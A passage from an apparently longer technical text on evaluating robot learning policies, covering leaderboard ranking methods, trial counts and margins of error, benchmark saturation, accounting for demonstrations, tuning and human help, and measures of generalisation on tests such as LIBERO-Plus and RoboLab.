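A wrong prior does not raise the error rate, provided the researchers set it before the first trial. It can make the evaluation take longer, but in the experiments neither good nor bad priors changed the number of trials much. For a towel-folding task, a video model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance, and AnyRank needed 195 trials with the prior and 204 without it. For putting a carrot in a bowl, the correlation was only 0.18, and AnyRank needed slightly more trials with the prior than without it.

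An extreme version gives the whole budget to the pair that looks easiest, then to the next. It needed only 188 trials to rank the towel-folding policies, but it can get stuck on a pair of nearly equal policies and never reach the remaining pairs.

### How far the RoboArena policies can be ranked

Badithela and colleagues applied several methods to RoboArena's data on seven policies. The policies' average progress scores, from 0 to 1, were as follows:

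| Label | Policy | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| A | π₀-FAST | 0.459 |
| B | PG-FAST | 0.430 |
| C | PG-FAST-Specialist | 0.428 |
| D | PG-FSQ | 0.419 |
| E | PG-Diff | 0.403 |
| F | π₀ | 0.350 |
| G | PG-Bin | 0.051 |

The next table gives the rankings at two stages of data collection. The leaderboard's method is a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties between trials.

| Method | After 2,450 trials | After 5,106 trials |
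|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | A > D > E > C > B > F > G | A > E > D > B > C > F > G |
| Task groups | D > A > C > B > E > F > G | A > D > B > C > E > F > G |
| AnyRank | A, B and C > F > G; D and E not separated from A, B, C or F | A, B, C, D and E tied > F > G |

Both Bradley–Terry methods gave a complete order each time, but the order changed as data accumulated. With all available data, AnyRank also placed A above E, but it still could not separate B, C and D from each other, from A or from E.

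A complete list doesn't show readers that the middle places are uncertain, and this is a more serious fault than the change in order. B and C have almost the same average, so any method that must put one first will probably switch their order at times.

Badithela and colleagues also call some of the orders incorrect. Nobody knows the policies' true averages, so they judged the orders against AnyRank's own ranking from all the data, at 90% confidence. In a comparison of A, E, F and G after 1,200 trials, the leaderboard's method put E above A, while the final AnyRank result put A above E. The version with task groups, which Atreya and colleagues had proposed, also put A above E.

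The standard is reasonable but not independent of the method it favours. Badithela and colleagues also state a 90% chance that the leaderboard's order was wrong. This reverses a conditional probability, the same error as in the theorem about N-SCORE, because AnyRank only limits how often such experiments produce a false claim.

AnyRank orders policies by average progress, while Bradley–Terry orders them by how often they win. Badithela and colleagues constructed an example in which the two rankings disagree even with unlimited data. One policy always completes eight or nine of ten steps, for an average progress of 0.85. Another completes all ten steps 70% of the time and none otherwise, for an average of 0.70. The second policy wins 70% of their comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it first.

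They treat that ranking as an error, but whether it is one depends on what the ranking is for. The first policy never finishes the task, so someone who needs a table set or a box sealed would choose the second, which would also rank higher by success rate.

Rankings are most clearly unreliable for policies that have had few trials. In a ranking of fifteen RoboArena policies, one came fourth after only eight comparisons. Its Bradley–Terry score was 0.43 ± 0.74, a range that contains the scores of every policy from second place to fourteenth. RoboArena later removed some policies from its leaderboard because they had too few evaluations.

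### Public tests in late 2026

*RoboDojo* has 18 tasks on physical robots, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. Each policy gets ten trials per task, and three people score every trial without knowing which policy was running. The main test uses published starting arrangements. Developers could tune their policies to these, so the organisers also check each submission on hidden arrangements. Developers must release the trained policy and its code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. The organisers publish recordings of the trials, and developers can appeal against a score.

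GigaAI's published rules for a 2026 competition on RoboChallenge's robots set 30 new tabletop tasks with ten trials each. A team may make at most 100 submissions across the 20 basic tasks, or an average of five per task. This limit is useful because the best score from several submissions, like the best score from several checkpoints, tends to overstate how good a policy is.

Some competitions use far fewer trials. In *RSS 2026 Workshop & Challenge* (2026), a contest at a robotics conference, teams had up to five trials on each of three tasks, such as inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The table ranks all the teams, placing one with three successes in fifteen trials just above three with two each. A difference of one success is very little evidence that one policy is better than another.

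Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, is larger. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the test has 16 tasks with 30 trials each, and six stations working in parallel can complete all 480 trials in a day. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for an overall success rate near 50%, assuming independent trials.

| Test | Trials per policy | Margin (percentage points) |
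|---|---|---|
| *RSS 2026 Workshop & Challenge* | 15 | ±25 |
| *RoboDojo*, physical robots | 180 | ±7 |
| RoboChallenge competition | 300 | ±6 |
| Ember-0 | 480 | ±4 |

*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a partnership with the AI platform Hugging Face, with more than 100 robots in 140 environments and a planned 10,000 hours of evaluation. The partners intend to publish every trial, including failures, which O'Shei expects to be useful for training robots to recover from mistakes.

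Published recordings also let outsiders check a ranking. PRM-as-a-Judge, for example, has rescored RoboChallenge's recordings with its own measures of progress.

RoboColiseum has a similar name, but it is unclear whether it is a separate project, so results published under the two names are best not combined. On 20 October 2026 it published a comparison of four multimodal models controlling robots. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) describes the result as a narrow win.

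Most laboratories still test their own models, as Y Combinator's *Robocurve* notes in describing a start-up that offers independent tests. Readers need to check what the headline score counts, whoever runs the test. Suppose a site reports 97% over 120 trials, including 60% on 20 trials of capping a pen. If both figures were success rates, the robot would have failed eight pen-capping trials, so it could have succeeded in at most 112 of the 120 trials, or 93%. The 97% must therefore reflect partial credit or unequal weighting of the tasks.

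### When a test becomes too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best policies score too high for it to distinguish them. By the formula for the number of trials, distinguishing success rates of 50% and 80% takes 36 trials per policy, but distinguishing 95% and 97% takes about 1,500. Paxton (2026), in *Some notes on robot evaluations*, quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who calls evaluation "the bottleneck" because getting a clear result takes so long once models do fairly well.

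Robot tests can now approach this point within months. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials on Ember-0, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 trials. XDOF expects models to saturate the test soon. The two results come from different sessions, so conditions may have changed. But with 480 trials per model, a gap of more than 21 points is too large to be due to chance and probably too large to be due to a small change in the setup.

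A new test can also be so hard that it fails to separate models. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026, tests robots in ten realistic workplaces on tasks such as making milk tea and working a till. According to the headline of 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored zero on manipulation. The result shows that both models are far from doing such jobs, but not which is closer. Progress scores would help separate them if the robots completed some of the steps.

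Changing the software around a model can also change its rank. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 on RoboDojo-Agent, a related leaderboard, while the leader, Manifold AI's WorldScape R²SI, scored 46.58, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. Entries on such a leaderboard may be whole systems, so differences in their scores may not come from the model alone.

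### One index from many tests

When tests saturate and new ones replace them, it becomes hard to follow progress over several years. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tries to solve this with a Robot Intelligence Index, which puts policies from different benchmarks on one scale. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

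This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, since 400 points correspond to an ability difference of ln 10, or about 2.3. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had 2,051 points and π₀, the leading policy of October 2024, had about 1,250. The difference gives odds of about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat π₀.

Such a scale compares policies that were never tested on the same benchmark. If X has odds of 10 to 1 against Y on a cloth-folding benchmark, and Y has the same odds against Z on a drawer-opening benchmark, the scale gives X odds of 100 to 1 against Z. This is valid only if the same ability determines results on both benchmarks, an assumption that failed in the three-policy example. The rating of a model tested on a single benchmark, as GPT-6.2 Sol was, depends entirely on this assumption. The index could also be biased if developers publish results mainly from benchmarks on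 which they do well.

Odds are also easy to mistake for capability. The leading policy's odds of outscoring π₀ rose from roughly 11 to 1 to 104 to 1 in three months, which Playground reports as a more than ninefold rise in relative capabilities. The corresponding probability rose from about 92% to 99%. A policy can outscore a weak rival nearly every time and still fail most of its tasks.

Playground also estimates that the odds have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months over the previous two years. Much of the faster rate comes from two releases, which are too few to establish a trend. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together raised the lead from about 20 to 1 to 104 to 1 in eight days.

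Simpler figures from the same analysis are more informative. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Because the benchmarks stayed the same, this is good evidence that progress on those tasks accelerated.

On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, another test on physical robots, the best language model fully completes about one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the share of tasks completed would reach nine in ten within a year at the pace of improvement since September, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

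## Counting data, tuning and human help

Even accurate success rates may not show which of two learning methods is better. Suppose two policies each succeed in 80% of trials on the same robot. One learned from 50 demonstrations with standard settings, and the other from 1,000 after its developers had spent a month adjusting the training program. A buyer can treat the two policies as equal, but a researcher comparing the methods also has to account for the difference in demonstrations and tuning.

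### The inputs to a learned result

The table lists the main inputs. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each correction to the network.

| Input | How to count it | Easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot experience | Hours, episodes or control steps | Data reused from earlier runs |
| Demonstrations | Number and minutes of recording | Discarded recordings |
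| Pretraining data | Hours or number of examples | Data behind a downloaded model |
| Simulator steps | Steps or simulated hours | Work on building the simulator |
| Computation | Processor hours, by type of processor | Computation while the robot runs |
| Hyperparameter search | Number of settings tried and cost of each | Early attempts that failed |
| Reward design | Hours of work, versions tried | Sensors added to measure the reward |
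| Resets | Number and minutes of labour | Resets during an episode |
| Human interventions | Number and minutes | Time spent watching |
| Sensors and hands | List of parts | Small modifications |

One input can often replace another. Balch's robots improved greatly between two timed physical trials, but they had trained in a simulator after the first, so counting only physical robot time would make it look as if they had needed almost no training. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that finds successful movements in a simulator, and proposes using recordings of them to train other policies. Those policies might need fewer human demonstrations but more computation.

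The number of demonstrations is a poor measure of how much data was collected when tasks differ in length. Fifty demonstrations of a 17-second task amount to 14 minutes of recording, while fifty of a three-minute task amount to two and a half hours.

Pretraining is harder to count because many tasks share it. The Toyota team's large behavior models learned from about 1,700 hours of robot data. If this pretraining saved ten hours of demonstrations on every new task, the hours saved would equal the hours of pretraining data after 170 tasks. A laboratory that downloads a pretrained model can reasonably count only the data it adds, provided it describes the result as learning from few *additional* demonstrations.

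### Robot hours and human hours

Suppose two methods each bring a robot to a 90% success rate at packing a box. Method A learns from 200 demonstrations, each taking half a minute of robot and operator time, including the reset. Method B starts with 20 such demonstrations and then practises for five hours by reinforcement learning, while a machine resets the scene. The operator takes over for a total of 20 minutes during practice.

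| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 100 minutes | 310 minutes |
| Labour, if the operator can leave between corrections | 100 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Labour, if the operator has to watch throughout | 100 minutes | 310 minutes |

Method A is better per robot hour, but Method B is better per hour of labour if the operator can leave. Method B then saves 70 minutes of labour but uses 210 more minutes of robot time, so it is cheaper when an hour of labour costs more than three times as much as an hour on the robot.

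If somebody has to watch throughout, method B is worse on both measures, unless one person can watch several robots. If one person watches four robots, each learning its own task, the labour per task falls to 10 + 300/4 = 85 minutes.

Method B resembles HIL-SERL, the 2024 method in which the robot learns from both its own attempts and the operator's corrections. In late 2025, the company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a large pretrained policy, π*0.6, and reported both success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

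Researchers count human help in different ways. *HiFun* plotted how often the operator intervened, but the operator's total time is also worth reporting, since ten corrections take 20 seconds if each lasts two seconds and five minutes if each lasts 30. Both measures also depend on the operator's habits. In *SmoothRL*, the operator intervened as needed to balance successes and failures, so fewer interventions would not necessarily have meant a better policy.

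Throughput needs a similar distinction. If a robot completes 36 boxes in an hour and the operator helps with 12 of them, the robot completes only 24 by itself.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that people cannot keep correcting robots on every new task until the robots are reliable enough. This objection is strongest if the hundredth task needs as much correction as the first. Experiments should therefore report the human labour needed for each additional task, because a total for a single task cannot show whether later tasks need less.

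### Four policies on a low-cost arm

In an experiment with the SO-101 arm, Cowling plotted results against the number of demonstrations. The robot had 30 seconds to put the green ball in the basket. The table shows success rates for the four policies. For π0.5 it gives results from the better of two ways of fine-tuning, and for Diffusion Policy it gives results from the better of two sets of recordings. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except those for Diffusion Policy, which come from 20 to 50.

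| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

π0.5 was far ahead of ACT with 25 demonstrations, but ACT was ahead with 100, so a study that used only one of these amounts would have ranked them according to which it chose. The leads of π0.5 with 12 and 25 demonstrations are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but ACT's leads of 18 points with 100 demonstrations and 15 points with 200 are not.

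The recordings show that when π0.5 stopped improving, its remaining failures were mostly in grasping. With 25 or more demonstrations, it reached the ball in 37 or 38 of every 40 trials but carried it in only 28 to 31. ACT failed later in the task as it received more demonstrations. With 12, its gripper usually closed beside the ball; with 25 or 50, it more often reached the ball and then dropped it; with 100, it rarely failed.

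Pretraining saved recording time but not computation. Recording 25 demonstrations takes about 7 minutes, not counting resets, and recording 100 takes about 28. One training run of π0.5, the pretrained model, took 10.6 hours on an A100 processor, while one of ACT took 4.6 hours on a slower A10G. For such a short task, recording another 75 demonstrations for ACT may take fewer resources than training π0.5. For a three-minute task, those 75 demonstrations would take almost four hours to record, which favours the pretrained model.

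Cowling points out that the experiment can't show whether extra demonstrations had stopped helping, because each kind of policy was trained for a fixed number of steps, however many demonstrations it had. π0.5 was trained on each recorded image about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only about twice with 200, so its results may have levelled off because it had too little training. Cowling also tested π0.5 in dimmer light than ACT, and both in dimmer light than in the demonstrations, which may have put π0.5 at a disadvantage. The same operator recorded the demonstrations and scored the trials, though Cowling later checked the scores against the recordings and corrected 27 of 1,340.

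### How an untuned baseline creates an advantage

The π0.5 row would have looked very different if Cowling had stopped after the first fine-tuning method, which almost always failed. That method trained *low-rank adapters*, small sets of added numbers that need little computation to train, and left the original network unchanged. The successful method trained all of the part of the network that produces movements, using the same demonstrations, learning rate and number of steps.

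With 50 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 18 of 40 trials, the adapter version of π0.5 in 1 of 30, and the other version of π0.5 in 27 of 40. A paper introducing ACT could therefore have reported that ACT performed much better or substantially worse than π0.5, depending on which fine-tuned version it used as the baseline.

The poor results may have come from the initial training settings rather than the adapters themselves. In one pilot with 100 demonstrations, raising the adapters' learning rate tenfold increased successes from 0 to 5 in ten trials, though this was only one training run.

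Preparing the data also counts as tuning. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 3 of 110 trials when trained on the original recordings, and in 49 of 150 after Cowling cut the motionless seconds from the start of each recording. Cowling never trained SmolVLA on the trimmed recordings. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 15 of the 21 trials in which the arm started moving, or 71%, about the same as π0.5 over all its trials. SmolVLA's low place in the table may therefore be due as much to the recordings as to the policy.

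Unequal tuning can create an advantage even when nobody deliberately weakens the baseline. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's success rates across settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers try 20 settings of their own method and keep the best, but use one typical setting for the baseline. On average, their method will come out about 19 points ahead. The gap will persist in new trials because the tuned policy really is better, but the researchers would be wrong to attribute the gap to their method.

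The usual remedy is an equal *tuning budget*, but it is not obvious what should be equal. Trying ten settings takes far more computation for a large network than for a small one. A method with ten adjustable settings may also need a longer search than a method with two, which is a real drawback of using it. An established baseline may already benefit from years of tuning by other people. A reasonable compromise is to start each method from its best published settings, allow each the same total of processor hours and robot trials, and publish every setting tried. As with checkpoints, the trials used to choose a setting should not count towards the final result. Cowling chose the second way of fine-tuning π0.5 after a pilot policy succeeded in nine of ten trials, and left that policy out of the main comparison.

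### Language models as robot policies

Counting inputs is especially hard for general-purpose language models, which held the top two places in Playground's index in November 2026. *JustRUA* (2026) describes this approach as using a model with no robot training. But Vedder writes that GPT-6 Astra's pretraining included first-person video and recordings of people steering robots. If that is right, Astra may need no demonstrations of a new task because it has already learned from demonstrations of other tasks.

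*VICTR* (2026) found that Astra understood the movements of a pair of robot arms it had not been trained on, though policies made for robots carried them out better. In a sorting task, the scoring was more lenient when Astra had no demonstrations, and an item counted as sorted if it ended up in any container. A success rate scored this way would not be comparable with one from a test that required the correct container.

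#### Help from the connecting software

A language model needs software to turn its output into movement, and that software can contain much of the skill. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Astra tidy an unfamiliar kitchen with a humanoid robot. They trained no new policy but gave Astra ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In earlier tests by the AI company Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

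The software that connects a model to a robot can change the model's results. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests when it looked at images and chose movements directly, but in 25% on the easier test when it could only pick from a list of ready-made movements. Time spent improving this software is therefore part of the tuning budget.

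Examples included in the model's instructions also count as demonstrations, even though they do not change the network. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists several studies that gave Astra demonstrations or feedback from earlier attempts in its instructions. By contrast, the self-correction experiments in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) carried no memory from one episode to the next.

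#### Costs while the robot runs

A small trained policy is expensive to produce but cheap to run. For its user, a language model is the opposite. Toropov paid about $5 per trial to use Astra. If the demonstrations and training for a small policy cost $500 and running it costs almost nothing, Astra becomes more expensive after about 100 trials.

Time is another resource to count. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) simulated 30 seconds of walking. Astra needed 250 calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, a total of about two and three quarter hours. The simulator paused during each call. A physical robot cannot pause in the middle of a fall, so a successful walk in such a simulation is weak evidence that the same system could keep a real robot on its feet.

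#### The humanoid test of November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten more new scenes, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files.

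| Model | Successful trials (of 100) | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked to its goal in every navigation trial. These four tasks apparently account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 trials. Astra's 61% success rate therefore averages tasks it has mastered with tasks it cannot yet do, and a different choice of ten tasks would change it a good deal.

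Each model's ten trials of a task all started from the same notes, so one lucky discovery in practice could have raised all ten results. In effect, each model had one training run per task. The gap of 18 successes between the first two models would have a p-value of about 0.01 only if the 100 trials were independent. The gap is good evidence that Astra, with the notes it had written, was better on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it would learn more from another five practice episodes.

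### Comparing systems and comparing methods

Artificial Analysis gave every model the same robot, tasks and amount of practice, but the models' developers had trained them on different data with different amounts of computation. The test is still a fair comparison of *available systems*, since a factory manager choosing between two robots has no reason to prefer the worse one because it cost less to train. Such a comparison needs to use equal test conditions and list everything the user has to supply, including demonstrations, practice, running costs and supervision.

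A comparison of *learning methods* needs more control, because researchers can claim that a new training rule caused an improvement only if they hold the other inputs equal or show how the result changes when those inputs vary. Otherwise they face the same difficulty as Matarić, whose single-goal and multiple-goal robots differed in both reward and algorithm. Cowling's study falls between the two kinds of comparison. Its policies all had the same demonstrations but differed in pretraining, computation and settings, and Cowling describes the result as a comparison of policies as people would typically run them.

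Equalizing one input can also make a comparison unequal in another way. A method designed to use a simulator cannot show its advantage if the rules forbid simulation, and a pretrained model given the same number of training steps as a small one may use far more computation. Researchers can instead show results for several budgets, for example by plotting success against demonstrations and then against processor hours. The choice of unit matters little if one method is ahead on both plots, but if the ranking changes between them, researchers have to state which budget their conclusion applies to.

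### Different robot bodies

ACT succeeded in 93% of trials on the SO-101 with 100 demonstrations, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 61% on the simulated G1. These results don't show that ACT is the better policy, because a small arm with a gripper and a walking humanoid have different tasks. Hardware differences are less obvious when two laboratories give similar arms the same task, but they can still affect the results. Cowling put silicone tape on the inside of the gripper to increase friction. A laboratory that repeated the experiment without the tape might see more dropped balls and blame the policy.

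Dividing a policy's success rate by that of a skilled person steering the same robot can remove some of the effect of hardware limits such as a weak gripper. If the policy succeeds in 72% of trials and the person in 90%, the normalised score is 0.80. A policy that succeeds in 60% on a clumsier robot, where the person manages 75%, gets the same score. The result also depends on the operator's skill and controls. If the person sees the scene directly while the policy has only camera images, a poor camera still lowers the policy's score.

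Changing a robot's body may help one method more than another. Suppose method A succeeds in 80% of trials and method B in 60% on a robot with a camera on its wrist. On a robot without that camera, A succeeds in 40% and B in 55%. Dividing both methods' results on a robot by the same number cannot change which method is ahead, so no such correction can make the ranking the same on both robots.

Researchers don't need a correction if they run both methods on each robot and compare them only within that robot. In this example, A would lead by 20 points with the wrist camera, and B would lead by 15 points without it. An average over the two robots would put A slightly ahead, which would be of little use to someone whose robot has no wrist camera.

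## Measuring generalisation, transfer and forgetting

A robot that folds shirts in a laboratory may later have to fold them under different lighting, learn to fold trousers, and still fold shirts afterwards. *Generalisation* is how well a policy works in conditions that differ from those of its training. *Transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on how quickly or how well a robot learns something new. *Forgetting* is the loss of old skills as the robot learns new ones. A learning method can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

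### Sorting changes of condition

The simplest measure of generalisation is the *generalisation drop* for a change c:

drop(c) = p₀ − p(c)

Here p₀ is the success rate in conditions like those in training, and p(c) is the rate after the change. Accidental changes can also lower a success rate, so both rates should come from the same test session.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a task by what they affect. A change is *visual* if the first camera images differ, *semantic* if the instruction differs, and *behavioural* if an expert would have to move differently. A change can have one, two or all three of these properties, which gives seven categories. The researchers divided these into 22 narrower axes, such as camera viewpoint. Most of the examples below start from the task "put carrot on plate".

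| Kind of change | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 4 | The plate is a different colour |
| Semantic | 5 | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | 2 | The carrot is heavier |
| Visual and behavioural | 5 | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | "Pick up the purple cup" becomes "pick up the blue cup", with a blue cup |
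| All three | 1 | A courgette replaces the carrot |

The seven combinations cover every case for a policy that works from images and instructions, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of axes is subjective. Their distinction between changes that require different movements and changes that do not is the useful part. The robot should move as it did before if only the plate's colour changes, but repeating those movements is a failure if the instruction names a different goal.

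The researchers then tested three policies on a physical robot arm at a sink. They used four base tasks and 55 changes to them, which covered 13 of the 22 axes. They ran five trials per policy and condition, for a total of 885. The carrot and knife tasks started from the same scene, so the robot had to use the instruction to know which object to move. All three policies did poorly on most axes. They were weak on semantic changes even though they were built on language models.

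Five trials are too few to judge a single condition, so only averages over many conditions are informative. For instance, training OpenVLA on a larger robot dataset raised its average success under visual and behavioural changes from 22% to 48% (p = 0.028). That was one of five such comparisons with published p-values, and none would be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### Success before and after a change

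Simulators allow far more trials. The most widely used simulated test for policies that follow instructions is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks on which many policies now succeed more than 95% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training tasks, with only slight shifts in the objects' positions.

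In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks one at a time. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the ten policies they tested.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| External camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
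| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

The first three policies score within three points of one another on the original tasks. When the external camera moves, OpenVLA-OFT's score falls by 37 points with a wrist camera and by 79 without one.

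The drop in success rate alone can mislead, because a policy with a lower original score cannot fall as far. Image noise lowers π₀-FAST's success rate by 10 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 20, but the two then succeed about equally often. A report should therefore give the original and perturbed success rates as well as the difference.

#### When a small drop is a bad sign

Rewording the instruction had one of the smallest effects on average. It had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT because the model largely ignored the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

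Zhou and colleagues found the same with instructions such as "xxx", and saw a robot try to grasp an object they had removed. A test of robustness to wording therefore needs a second test in which the correct action changes.

#### Size and combination of changes

In the LIBERO-PRO tests, success fell close to zero when objects were moved to new positions, although π0.5 still reached 38% on one group of tasks. In the table above, π₀ keeps 70% after a change of layout. These results are compatible because the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus include adding irrelevant objects as well as moving the target, and the size of a move also matters.

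*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests each change at three levels of severity. As the camera shift grew, the success rate of the policy GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% and then 29%. For brightness, the three rates were 62%, 66.5% and 61%. A single success rate for "camera changes" therefore describes performance at only one level of severity.

Changes can also make each other worse. If two changes a and b acted independently, each would multiply the success rate by its own factor, and the rate under both would be

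p(a and b) = p(a) · p(b) / p₀

If the effects of camera and layout changes were independent, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with both would be 0.597 × 0.771 / 0.971, or 47%. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, success was consistently lower than independence would predict. Testing changes one at a time is therefore likely to overestimate success in a kitchen where several things differ at once.

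#### Newer policies and RoboLab

The gap has narrowed since 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 96.8% of LIBERO trials and, without extra training, 80.0% of trials on the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT had reached 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Changes in geometry remain difficult. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds in 98.3% of trials with changed lighting, but only 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose.

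Policies tested on LIBERO have usually been trained in the same simulator. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) instead used 120 simulated tasks to test policies fine-tuned on recordings from physical robots. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of trials with normal instructions and 15.3% with vague ones.

On two simple tasks, the researchers also changed the scene. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of trials when the external camera moved but 60% when the wrist camera did. A wrist camera may protect a policy against changes elsewhere, but the policy then depends on that camera staying in place. The success rate was 95% when objects were moved by up to 20 cm and 62.5% when they were moved by up to 30 cm. The results table has no row for the unchanged scene, so readers cannot calculate the drops. The paper describes the models as robust to lighting, which fits π0.5, with 90–100% success,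 but not π₀, which failed every trial with strong shadows and succeeded in 70% in dim light.

### One average over many conditions

The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark contains 10,030 changed tasks and gives each policy a total score. This is a weighted average,

total = Σ w(c) · p(c), summed over the kinds of change

where w(c) is the share of test tasks with change c, between 11% and 16% for each kind. OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scores 55.8% and π₀ scores 53.6%. Without the tasks that change the robot's starting pose, the scores are 59.0% and 62.3%, and π₀ is ahead.

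If the other kinds of change stay in the same proportions to one another, the two policies would have equal totals if about 9% of tasks involved a new starting pose. The benchmark's share is 15%, but this does not measure how often starting poses vary in a factory or a home. Fei and colleagues generated equal numbers of tasks for each kind of change, then removed those that most policies could solve. π₀ is the better choice for a buyer whose robot always returns to the same pose, despite its lower total.

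Such a total can track progress on a fixed test, but it does not estimate how often a robot will succeed in use. That estimate would need weights based on the conditions where the robot will work, for instance from a month's record of how often the lighting, camera and objects change there. Without such a record, the separate success rates are more useful because readers can apply their own weights.

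The choice of weights for the average doesn't always affect which policy ranks higher. For example, OpenVLA-OFT scores at least as high as RIPT-VLA on all seven kinds of change, so it has the higher average under almost any weights, although some of its leads are small enough to be due to chance.

Averaging scores within one kind of change can be just as doubtful. In Gao and colleagues' physical tests, policies that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the others (an average correlation of 0.84). Between semantic axes the average correlation was −0.07, so understanding a reworded instruction and recognising an object by its colour are apparently different abilities. *Ego2Robot* (2026) makes a related objection to single scores from tests such as RoboArena that change many things at once.

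### Establishing that a condition is unseen

Whether a test condition is "unseen" depends on the training data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on about 20,000 more simulated recordings with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose, which the recordings did not vary. The camera angles in training differed from those in the test by 5°, so the training data included views very similar to the test views, though not the exact ones.

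*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty relative to a particular dataset. A test task is *in-distribution* if at least one demonstration matches both its appearance and the movement it requires. It tests visual generalisation if some demonstration matches the movement but none matches both, and behavioural generalisation if none matches the movement.

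Their program searches the dataset for the most similar demonstrations and has a vision-language model compare them with the test. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it classified 92.5% of cases correctly for pick-and-place, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2% for folding a dress. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The program is therefore unreliable when the differences are subtle, but it did find questionable labels in earlier tests, including scenes labelled as familiar that had people in the background.

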